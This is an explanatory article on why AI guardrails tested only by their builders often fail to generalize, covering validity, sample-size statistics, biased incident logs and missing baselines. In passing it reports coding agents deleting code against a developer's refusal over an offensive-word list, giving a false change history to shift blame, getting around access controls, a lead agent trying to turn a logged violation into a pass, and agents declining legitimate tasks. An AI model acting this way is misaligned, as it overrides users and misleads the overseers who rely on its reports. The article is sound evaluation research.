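# Why Safety Tools Validated Only by Their Builders Often Fail to Generalize

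## What guardrails are and what it means for a test result to generalize

A guardrail is a tool outside an AI model that checks or restricts what the AI system reads, writes or does. Companies put guardrails on chatbots to keep them from giving out dangerous instructions. Programmers put them on AI agents, which are models that run commands and edit files on a computer, to keep the agents from deleting work or leaking passwords. The people who build a guardrail are usually the first to test it, and for many guardrails they are the only ones. Their test produces a number, such as the share of attacks the tool stopped, and other people then rely on that number in settings where nobody has tested the tool. The result generalizes if it still holds in those settings.

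### Kinds of guardrail

The most familiar guardrails are classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden. An input classifier checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Both either allow or block the text, according to *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a bomb, the classifier blocks the request and the user sees a stock refusal. Some classifiers match text against a list of patterns. Others are statistical models trained on labelled examples, or large language models instructed to judge the text.

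Permission checkers judge actions instead of text. For example, they decide whether a coding agent may delete a folder or send a file to an outside server. Users previously had to make these decisions themselves, one prompt at a time, and a permission checker now makes many of them. In the auto mode of the coding agent Claude Code, a classifier checks each of the agent's actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

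A written rule file is a page of plain instructions, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent loads at the start of a session. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes one such file in a personal repository (a folder of files with a full history of changes). One of its rules is to check the newest log entry first, so that the agent does not quote a decision that a later entry reversed. The file is advice, so nothing happens if the model ignores the rule.

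Coded checks do not depend on the model's cooperation. In the same repository, a short program inspects every command before it runs and stops destructive ones, such as a `git reset --hard` that would wipe out unsaved changes. Another program inspects each batch of changes before the repository accepts it and rejects any that contain, for example, something that looks like a password. But a coded check catches only the patterns its author thought to write down.

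### Miss rate and false-block rate

A guardrail can go wrong in two ways. It can let a harmful or unauthorized case through, or it can block a legitimate one. Every case in a test therefore falls into one of four cells:

| | Guardrail allows | Guardrail blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorized case | Miss (M) | Correct block (B) |
| Legitimate case | Correct pass (P) | False block (F) |

The two error rates each use one row of the table:

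$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{M}{M+B} \qquad\qquad \text{false-block rate} = \frac{F}{F+P}$$

Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates, and Wang and colleagues call the miss rate the "Pass Guardrail Rate". The catch rate, which builders quote more often, is one minus the miss rate. A rule file doesn't return a verdict, so a miss means that the model did something the file forbids.

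Neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate means much alone, because a guardrail can get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false-block rate of zero by allowing everything. Even together, the two rates can mislead when the mix of cases in the test differs from the mix in use. For example, a permission checker with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%, tested on 100 harmful and 100 legitimate commands, blocks 95 commands, 90 of them correctly. If only one command in a thousand is harmful in use, then out of 10,000 commands the same checker blocks 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 500 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. Its error rates haven't changed, but a user who sees almost nothing except false alarms may well switch it off.

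Even when a guardrail misses an attack, the model behind it may refuse to produce harmful content. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model produces the harmful content. The same guardrail with the same miss rate can therefore lead to much more harm with a compliant model than with a cautious one.

### Internal, external and construct validity

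Suppose a programmer's AI agent deletes a day of unsaved notes. The programmer writes code to check for the command that deleted them, loses no notes over the next month, and publishes the check with the claim that it prevents data loss. Social scientists developed terms for the possible flaws in such a claim long before AI agents existed.

Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a guide written for research on teaching, separated two questions. The first, internal validity, is whether the treatment made a difference in the particular case under study. They called it the basic minimum needed to interpret any experiment. The programmer's check, for example, may not have made the difference if the programmer also moved to a newer model that month, or stopped giving the agent the kind of job that led to the accident. Shadish, Cook and Campbell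 (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define an effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the treatment. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so a researcher can only approximate it, for instance by running the same job with the check switched off.

External validity is the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. The check may have saved the notes on this machine but do nothing for a colleague whose agent deletes files with a different command. Campbell and Stanley thought this question "never completely answerable", for the same reason that no number of past observations can settle what will happen next.

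The third idea, construct validity, is the extent to which the particular things a study counts match the general words in its claim, such as "data loss" or "harmful request". *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2023) describes it as a matter of using indicators for a concept that nobody can measure directly. The programmer's indicator is the number of losses the programmer noticed, so a file that vanished without anyone missing it counts as a success. The problem is harder for permission checkers, because the same action, such as deleting a folder, can be authorized or unauthorized depending on what the user wanted.

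Software engineers adopted this scheme mainly through the textbook by Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, *Experimentation in Software Engineering* (second edition, 2024). Cruzes and ben Othmane, in *Threats to Validity in Empirical Software Security Research*, trace its adoption and apply the categories to security. A fourth category, conclusion validity, covers whether the data are good enough to show any relationship between the treatment and the outcome.

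Shadish and colleagues write that validity belongs to an inference, never to a method. The programmer's month of use may justify "this check stopped that command on this machine" but not "this check prevents data loss". They also write that a design choice that helps one kind of validity often hurts another. Rerunning a past accident in a sealed copy of the repository makes it much clearer what the check did, but it also removes most of what makes daily work unpredictable.

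### What a result has to carry across

Shadish and colleagues, building on the psychologist Lee Cronbach, describe any experiment as a set of units, treatments, observations and settings at a particular time. Each of these can change between the test and the place where someone wants to use the result. For guardrails, the most important changes are in people, projects, models, threats and time.

Other people give an agent different jobs, word them differently and tolerate different risks. Other projects have their own file names, tools and conventions, so a check written for one repository's folder structure may match nothing in another. Models make different mistakes, so a rule that corrects one model's bad habit can be useless for a model that never had the habit or doesn't follow the rule. All of these also change over time, as companies replace models and projects grow.

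Threats are the attacks and accidents that a guardrail is meant to stop. Attackers may well know how the guardrail works and look for whatever it lets through. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks applies only to those attacks, so it can be out of date as soon as someone tries a different one.

A result can be genuine and still fail to generalize. In the 1990s, Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston reported that a drug, Endostatin, shrank tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected researchers could not reproduce this, even with drug shipped from Folkman's laboratory, until they visited to learn how to make, transport, store and inject it. Shadish and colleagues, who recount the case, quote an observer who called this the "in-our-hands" phenomenon, in which the original team did not know which of its own habits mattered. The builder of a guardrail is often in the same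 position. Someone who wrote a rule file also knows things that are not in the file, such as when to start a fresh session, which jobs not to delegate and what a strange answer from the agent usually means.

### Builder-only validation

Testing a guardrail involves five jobs: choosing the cases, labeling each one as harmful or legitimate, running the tool on them, scoring the results, and reporting them. Whoever runs the tool also picks the settings and decides when to retry a crashed run. Whoever scores the results has to decide, for example, whether an agent that starts a forbidden deletion and stops halfway counts as a pass or a failure. Whoever reports them chooses which to publish and what to call them. In builder-only validation, the people who made the tool do all five jobs themselves.

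Each of these jobs involves judgement calls, and the builder knows which way each call would push the number, so bias can enter without dishonesty. Cruzes and ben Othmane list "experimenter bias" among the problems of security research, meaning that a researcher classifies data by personal perception rather than by an objective measure. Shadish and colleagues note that all researchers find it hard to criticize their own work, and suspect that critics found most known flaws in studies after the studies were done.

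The jobs can also be split. A company may hire outsiders to write the attacks but score the results itself, or it may let an outside laboratory run everything and then decide whether to publish. "Independently tested" is therefore vague unless the reader knows who did which job.

Builder-only tests usually also cover only one developer, one project and one model. This narrow range is a separate problem from who did the testing, since a large company can test its own tool on thousands of projects and an outside laboratory can test it on just one. In practice the two problems tend to occur together, because the easiest place to test a tool is where its author already works. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study, an unusually explicit case, one person wrote the rules and checks, kept the record of failures and chose which of them to replay, all in one repository, though on more than one model. The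 paper calls its results exploratory because they come from a single repository with three runs per condition.

### What a small number of cases can show

Tests of this kind are often small, and chance alone can then move the result a good deal. Suppose a guardrail misses 6 of 60 harmful cases. The estimated miss rate is 10%, but another 60 cases from the same source might have produced 3 misses or 10. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For an observed proportion $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, the textbook approximation is

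$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

which here gives a range from 2.4% to 17.6%. The "95%" describes the procedure: if someone repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 60 misses in 600 cases the estimate is still 10%, and the interval shrinks to between 7.6% and 12.4%. The approximation is rough when samples are small or rates are close to zero. A common refinement, the Wilson interval, gives 4.7% to 20.1% for the 6 misses in 60.

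At zero misses the textbook formula breaks down completely. It returns 0% plus or minus nothing, as if a clean record proved a perfect tool. The right tool here is the rule of three. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

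$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a guardrail that missed 0 of 60 harmful cases may still have a miss rate as high as 3/60, or 5% (the exact limit is 4.9%). Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 cases without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without complications to use the rule for samples of more than 30. Some software sets a stricter limit. GraphPad, for example, explains that its program Prism leaves a 2.5% chance that the true rate is higher, compared with 5% under the rule of three. Prism's standard gives an exact limit of 6.0% for 0 of 60.

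For a miss rate, the $n$ in these formulas is the number of harmful cases. If the agent attempted something dangerous in only 4 of 60 working sessions and the guardrail stopped it each time, $n$ is 4, not 60, and the exact calculation allows a miss rate of up to 53%. The cases must also be independent. Sixty rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than sixty different attacks, because a guardrail that recognizes one rewording will probably recognize the others.

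Both calculations account only for chance. They assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases and that the labels and scoring are correct. A builder with 3,000 clean cases from one repository has a narrow interval for that repository, but the interval does not show how far someone with a different project, model and attackers can trust the number.

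## How the choice of incidents distorts a measured catch rate

Many builders take their test cases from an incident log, which contains only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. These are not a random sample of all failures, and the difference usually makes the guardrail look better than it is.

### From accident to test case

After a failure, someone has to notice it, log it, judge it worth a rule and turn it into a test. Some failures drop out at each step.

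People notice failures that are sudden and obvious. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of failures by coding agents, describes an agent that chose an enterprise-grade database when a developer asked it to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, and might never have noticed a smaller overcharge. Which failures get recorded also depends on how hard people look. In one ledger of 118 agent failures, a single day of searching produced most of the entries in the largest class. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another company's systems during a security test. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

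Many failures that people notice never reach a log. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered reports of deceptive AI behaviour from posts on X, gives some reasons. Confidentiality often prevents professional developers from sharing transcripts, less technical users may not realise that anything odd has happened, and people tend to post only what is dramatic. Disclosure can also take months. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website in May and August (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026).

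The builder then decides which logged failures to write rules for. This step favours failures that a guardrail can catch, because it is easier to write a check for a deletion command than for a misleading summary of a day's work. Turning failures into tests also favours those with good records. *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for turning users' complaints about coding agents into tests, kept only reports with enough evidence to reconstruct the behaviour, such as a transcript or a log of commands. Someone likewise had to notice, record and select each of the 52 incidents in Anthropic's test of auto mode.

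Testing a rule on the incident that inspired it is circular, because the builder wrote the rule to pass that test. Suppose a log holds 20 destructive commands and the builder writes a check that blocks only those exact 20 strings. The check catches 100% of the log, but a command with an extra space may get past it. A better check that detects what made the commands dangerous would also score 100%, so the score doesn't show which check is better. Rerunning old incidents is still useful for confirming that the check works as intended and that later edits haven't broken it, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the check will catch the next incident.

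### How a 54% catch rate becomes 90%

The log can mislead even if the builder tests only on logged incidents that played no part in writing the rules. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions, and people notice and log 40 of them. The guardrail would catch 36 of those 40, but only 18 of the other 60:

| | Dangerous actions | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed and logged | 40 | 36 | 90% |
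| Never logged | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 54 | 54% |

The builder can see only the first row and reports 90%. If $q$ is the share of dangerous actions that people log, the true catch rate is a weighted average of the rates for logged and unlogged actions:

$$c = q\,c_{\text{logged}} + (1-q)\,c_{\text{unlogged}} = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

A bigger log doesn't help. With 360 catches in 400 logged actions, the textbook 95% interval runs from 87% to 93%, which is narrower but still excludes 54%. Without any information on the unlogged actions, the guardrail might catch none of them or all of them, so the builder can only place the true rate between 36% and 96%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends such bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed, for data from incident databases. The bounds widen as the unreported share grows,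 and a builder usually doesn't know that share.

The 90% catch rate would be accurate if an action's chance of being logged were unrelated to the guardrail's chance of catching it. The rate is probably too high when the same features, such as a recognisable command and immediate damage, make a failure easy for both people and programs to spot. A measured rate can also be too low if the guardrail is already in use and people log only the damage that gets past it, because the log will then consist mostly of misses.

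### How much goes unrecorded

The best evidence on the share of incidents that go unlogged comes from hospitals, where investigators had their own list of harmful events to compare with the hospitals' records. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, traced events identified in an earlier investigation of Medicare patients. Of 266 events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' reporting systems, and it was unclear whether another 16% had been recorded, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and fewer still led to improvements.

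AI has no comparable check, but the public databases probably miss far more. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who submit mostly news articles, almost all in English. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that the database is neither complete nor representative, and that such data typically reflect people's reporting habits more than what happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

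*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 2025 chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with US users. A search of the AI Incident Database for that year found 12 matching entries. Two of these summarised many conversations at once, but the 12 entries together cover at most about 110,000 conversations, less than 3% of the estimate. The 4 million figure is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, and it includes conversations after which nobody came to harm. Still, the true number would have to be far lower for the database to hold even half of the cases.

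Legal reporting duties have not yet closed the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports.

### Failures without a denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. A log of failures doesn't record the opportunities, so thirty deletions could come from 300 working sessions or from 300,000. The false-block rate is even harder to estimate from such a log, because its denominator is the number of legitimate actions, which the log omits.

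Counting incidents without a denominator can even make a falling rate of harm look like a rising one. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful conversations about self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%.

Al Hasan and Biswas's careful study of incidents has this limit. They collected 16,586 issues (public bug reports and complaints) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Three people read those and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational impact. This left 547 incidents, about 3% of the original issues, and the researchers rated 326 of them high or critical in severity.

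The researchers collected confirmed failures, not agent runs in general, so they say they cannot estimate how likely an agent is to fail at a given task. Bug fixing and system setup account for more than 65% of the incidents, but they may also make up much of what people ask agents to do. The researchers also acknowledge that issue trackers favour visible, severe failures, that public trackers probably under-represent companies' internal use, and that their filter may have dropped poorly documented cases.

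One of the paper's numbered findings, that "autonomous agents rarely fail safely", goes further than its data allow. The finding is based on nearly 60% of the incidents being severe, but users have little reason to file a safety complaint when an agent gets stuck, stops and explains the problem. Safe failures could be a hundred times as common as dangerous ones and the data would look much the same.

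### What rarity does to a good-looking tool

The missing denominator matters most when dangerous actions are rare. The permission checker described earlier, with its 5% false-block rate, produced almost nothing but false alarms. A guardrail with the same 90% catch rate and a false-block rate of only 1% still has this problem when one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and the guardrail blocks 90 of them. It also blocks 1% of the 99,900 legitimate actions, which is 999. With $\pi$ for the share of actions that are dangerous, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

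$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

If the true catch rate is 54%, as in the example of the 100 dangerous actions, the share falls to about 5%.

For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to be about 0.09%. By the rule of three, a builder would need around 3,300 legitimate actions with no false blocks to support that claim, and a collection of past accidents cannot supply those actions.

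An 8% share means about 11 needless interruptions for each dangerous action stopped. The guardrail is still worth using if an interruption takes one click to resolve and an accident would destroy a day's work, but not if each block halts an overnight job or users start approving everything without reading. To judge this, the builder needs an estimate of how rare dangerous actions are, and can't get one from the log.

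### Why builders should still study incidents

Incidents are nevertheless the best source of ideas about what to guard against. Al Hasan and Biswas compared their 547 incidents with 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code. Destructive operations, such as deleting files without permission, appeared in 134 incidents, and agents got around access controls in 100. None of the papers covered either problem. By contrast, six papers dealt with agents importing software packages that don't exist, which came up in one incident. The researchers point out that the two sets of counts don't measure the same thing, but a test designer who had read only the papers would have missed some of the most common complaints.

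Some of the incidents are also odd enough that people would be unlikely to invent them. One developer was writing a filter to block offensive usernames, which required a list of offensive words. The agent objected to the list and deleted the code, even after the developer had refused it permission to do so. In another case, an agent crashed a program and then gave a false history of changes that shifted the blame away from its own edits.

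Testers can also find new failures by varying incidents instead of replaying them. Dai and colleagues broke 400 user reports down into 47 patterns of work and 128 types of action, then combined these into 647 new test tasks. Three coding agents, running on five models in all, produced 642 confirmed failures on those tasks.

### AgentGuard and the limits of a split by task

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, used those 642 failures, which came from 382 tasks, to build and test a guardrail. To avoid circularity, they sensibly set aside 100 tasks for testing and built the guardrail from the other 282, which had produced 461 failure traces (step-by-step records of what the agent did). They extracted one finding about what went wrong from each trace, turned it into a rule, and merged overlapping rules until 15 remained.

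Each guardrail includes when it applies, what not to do, what to do instead and any exceptions. For example, if a test exposes a bug, the agent should fix the bug rather than weaken the test, unless the task is to correct the test. Like a rule file, the guardrails are only advice to the agent.

Dai and Wang ran each of the 100 tasks three times with the guardrails and three times without, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. Every task combined legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

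| Share of 300 runs | Agent alone | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Any abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused | 0% | 19.3% |
| Fully successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The fall in abnormal actions is far too large to be chance, but the fall in completed legitimate work could be due to chance. Dai and Wang compared the agent with guardrails only to the agent without them. They didn't test a short general instruction, such as "stay within the task and report failures honestly", so the experiment can't show whether the 461 traces helped more than such an instruction would have. The reviewers could also see which runs had the guardrails.

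The choice of tasks also affects the starting failure rate. The same agent and model produced 119 confirmed failures in 647 runs in *ABTest*, or about 18%, compared with 69% in *AGENTGUARD*. One likely reason is that *AGENTGUARD* includes only tasks on which some agent had already failed. Another is that its reviewers read every run, whereas in *ABTest* people checked only the runs that an automatic detector had flagged. Every task in the *AGENTGUARD* test also contains a planted problem, so the test doesn't measure how often the guardrails would interfere with ordinary tasks, most of which contain none.

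Splitting by task rules out the most obvious circularity, where a rule passes because the builder wrote it for that task. It shows that lessons from some of these tasks carry over to others. But all 382 tasks came from the same 47 patterns, about eight tasks per pattern, so most of the held-out tasks probably closely resembled tasks the rules were based on. A language model wrote all of them to the same template, and they all take place in one repository, the Python library Click. A stricter split would keep all tasks built on the same pattern on one side, and an even stricter one would take the test tasks from a source unrelated to *ABTest*.

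## Case studies without a comparison

Dai and Wang at least ran the same tasks with and without their guardrails. Many reports on rule files and coded checks have no such comparison. They describe how an agent made a mistake, the developer added a rule, and the mistake did not come back, and they conclude that the rule worked. That conclusion can be false even if the events are described accurately, because the mistake might not have come back without the rule either.

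### Why a failure may stop without the rule

Many failures are rare. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per session of wiping out unsaved notes. A developer who has just lost a day's notes adds a rule that does nothing, then works through another 50 sessions. The chance that the agent wipes out no notes in those sessions is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, so the useless rule will probably look like a success. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 sessions to bring this chance down to 5%. Timing makes the problem worse, because developers tend to write rules after an unusually bad week, and the next week would usually be ordinary even without the rule.

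As with the programmer's lost notes, a newer model or a change of work may be the real reason mistakes decline. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes how one developer built an exam-grading program with an AI assistant, using three successive Claude models. The work also changes during a project, so networking mistakes end once the networking code is finished. Developers also learn which jobs to keep for themselves and how to word their requests for the rest.

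A failure can seem to have stopped when people have only stopped looking for it. The ledger of 118 agent failures mentioned earlier, from Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, covers about six weeks. Its largest class, with 48 cases, was stale documentation, meaning statements in the repository's files that later changes had made false. The author found 35 of these on 14 October 2026 by auditing the whole repository. Without those 35, stale documentation would account for 13 of 83 failures and would have looked like a modest problem.

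Even regular audits can miss many errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested the repository's monthly language-model audit on 47 known stale statements. One run with the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found half of them on average, and nine runs on three models all missed the same 12. The true detection rate may be lower, because 22 of the 47 came from an earlier language-model audit. By contrast, Sonnet 5.5 found 80% of the 20 errors the author planted. A builder who tested the audit only on planted errors would have greatly overestimated it.

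### What a count of blocked actions measures

The number of commands a coded check blocks doesn't show how much harm it prevented, because a block prevents harm only if the command would otherwise have run and done damage. In 74 logged sessions, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's command check blocked 13 of 19 commands that delete a folder and its contents, and all four attempts to overwrite the shared history. But agents also delete temporary folders, which does no harm. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi extracted only the counts because the transcripts contain personal data, so readers can't tell how many of the 17 blocked commands would have destroyed anything of value.

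A guardrail with more false alarms can have a higher count of blocks than a better one. The check for `git reset --hard` blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and did it again weeks later. An agent that tries a blocked command in three wordings adds three blocks for one possible accident. Misses leave the count unchanged, and the same check would have let `git reset --hard` through if an option had followed `git`.

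*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) gives a rare breakdown of such a count. Its workflow compares the files in a project with a list of permitted changes after each block of tasks. In 247 checks, the agent in charge flagged 11 for changes that no task had declared. A cloud-sync program that altered files in the background caused six of these, and a test that rebuilt some files caused one. Another three came from changes that the agent in charge made outside any task. According to most of the records, it made them because the authors had asked for them. Only one came from the agent that carried out the tasks, which had run an extra check and left temporary files behind.

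### Five failures replayed with and without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study is unusual because the author tried to find out what would have happened without the fixes. The log alone was not enough to determine this. Of the 118 failures, 39 recurred after the fix and 8 did not recur for at least a week. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because the study ended within a week of the fix. Also, nearly half of the fixes only corrected a document, without adding a rule or check.

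The author therefore chose five past failures and made two isolated copies of the repository for each, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Both copies had the same neutral note in their history, so that the agent could not tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted each original task three times in each copy:

| Past failure | Fix | Failed without fix | Failed with fix | Did the runs test the fix? |
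|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts in the documentation | Coded check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| Quoted a decision that had been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Used a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Coded check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, the agent never wrote the dash |
| Wiped out unsaved notes with a reset | Coded check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | No, the agent never tried the command |
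| Overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined | Declined | No |

The agent finished four tasks, and in three of them neither copy failed. In a before-and-after report, all three fixes would have counted as successes.

The outdated counts are the exception. Without the check, the agent left at least one wrong number in every run. In the two finished runs with the check, it rejected the agent's first attempt to save the change and listed the wrong lines and the right count, and the agent corrected them. A third run with the check ended early because the agent declined the task. If the check had made no difference, the three failures could have fallen on any three of the five finished runs. Only one of the ten possible combinations puts every failure in the copy without the check, so the one-sided p-value is 0.10, the lowest these five runs could have given. Still, the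 records show the check catching the error and the agent fixing it, which is better evidence that the check works on this task than the p-value suggests.

The evidence that a rule has become unnecessary is much weaker. Only the reversed-decision task removed a written rule and then put the agent in the situation the rule was for. The agent made no mistakes in three runs, but by the exact calculation for zero failures, its true failure rate could be as high as 63%. The copy "without the fix" still contained every earlier rule, so the result shows at most that this rule added nothing to the others.

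Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated two of the tasks on other models to find out whether upgrades explained the missing failures. The older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, used the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 cover letters, although a written rule banned it throughout. One of those letters had no coded check, and in the other the check rejected the letter and the agent removed the dash. Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 12 letters without a dash. This fits the upgrade explanation, but if all the models were equally prone to the mistake, both dashes would still fall among the older models' letters about 24% of the time. On the time estimates, Sonnet 4.5 was off by at least a factor of two in 2 of 3 runs without the written rule and 2 of 3 with it. Gemini made no such error in the three runs it completed.

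The missing results are from runs the agents declined. Under the repository's rules, agents should put off inessential work when a deadline is near. The copies dated from earlier, but the agents read the real date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines looked imminent. Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 each declined all six of their estimation runs, and Gemini declined three of six. Sonnet 5.5 also declined one other run.

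The author acknowledges other limits. Besides building and testing the fixes, the author settled every disagreement over how to classify the failures. The reconstructed prompts may lack whatever triggered the original mistakes. Those mistakes happened on Claude Opus models and in Google's Antigravity tool, but the main replay used Sonnet, so their absence from the replay doesn't show that an upgrade fixed them. Even so, the 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so other builders have little excuse for skipping the comparison.

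A larger experiment shows how badly a case study without a comparison can mislead. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents on small programming projects with a rule file, with no file, or with a neutral file of the same length. The bugs that the author's checkers looked for never appeared under any condition, so with only the rule-file runs, the author could have reported a perfect record. The comparison showed that agents did worse with the rule file. Across four agents, the share of hidden tests passed fell from 98.2% without the file to 90.9% with it. Nearly all of the drop came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule required an extra safeguard in the code, another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the author had not noticed that the two conflicted.

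### Reports with no control

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes 283 sessions of building a multiplayer game with Claude Code. The developer, a chemist by training, wrote a rule file, 19 specialist agents and 34 documents explaining parts of the program. Four case studies illustrate how these helped. In one, a document on how the game saves data came up in 74 sessions, and no saving bugs appeared. In another, an agent built a new menu correctly on the first attempt after the developer had written down the lessons from an earlier menu that had caused trouble.

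Although there were 74 sessions, only five later features involved saving data. If those were the real opportunities for a bug, the absence of bugs is compatible with a bug rate of up to 45%, and no one knows what the rate would have been without the document. The second menu may also have gone well because the developer understood the problem by then. Vasilopoulos writes that "No causal relationships are claimed" and acknowledges that the developer's growing experience is a possible confounder. Yet the same paper states that the document on menus "prevented" the agent from repeating its trial and error, and readers are likely to remember that claim better than the caveat.

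Abdo and Brom are more consistent. They followed nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects and mainly claim that their records show where the controls held and where they failed. They say that without a comparison condition, they cannot credit the controls for the small number of unauthorized changes. They also doubt their own records, because the agent in charge both ran the checks and judged the results. That agent once logged a violation and seconds later tried to change the verdict to a pass, but edited the wrong line.

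Weber and colleagues claim that AI assistants make writing code so easy that checking it becomes the bottleneck. In their case study, the developer was also the program's user and the expert on grading. The report compares code changes before and after the developer blocked the assistant from changing the main version of the program directly. On one day before the block, the assistant skipped the agreed steps, and only 5 of 39 changes had a written specification. Afterward, 22 of 27 did. Weber and colleagues rightly call this "anecdotal evidence". The block only forced changes through a review step, so much of the improvement may have come from the developer, who had just discovered how much she had missed.

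### A ladder of baselines

Running the task without the guardrail is the lowest of several comparisons that a builder can make. Each one further up rules out another cheap explanation for a good score:

| Baseline | If the guardrail does no better |
|---|---|
| No tool | The failure would not have happened anyway |
| Block everything | The guardrail can't tell harmful cases from legitimate ones |
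| Keyword rule | A few lines of code would do the same job |
| General model with a short prompt | The special training or design adds nothing |
| Human reviewer | The guardrail saves labour at best |
| Best rival tool | Users should choose the rival |

A builder needs only the first step to claim that a tool is "better than nothing", but needs the last to call it "state of the art". The human baseline can also be lower than it sounds, since users approve 93% of an agent's permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites.

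The short prompt has embarrassed the most products. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested five specialized guardrails on BELLS, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, some asked directly and some wrapped in a jailbreak. They gave the same requests to general models with a prompt of a few lines, which asked for a 1 if the request was harmful and a 0 if not. The BELLS score combines the two catch rates with the false-block rate $f$ on harmless direct requests:

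$$\text{score} = \tfrac14\, c_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac14\, c_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac12\,(1-f)$$

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Direct requests caught | False-block rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, short prompt | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short prompt | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large, short prompt | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.83 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.82 |
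| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.81 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.70 |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.67 |
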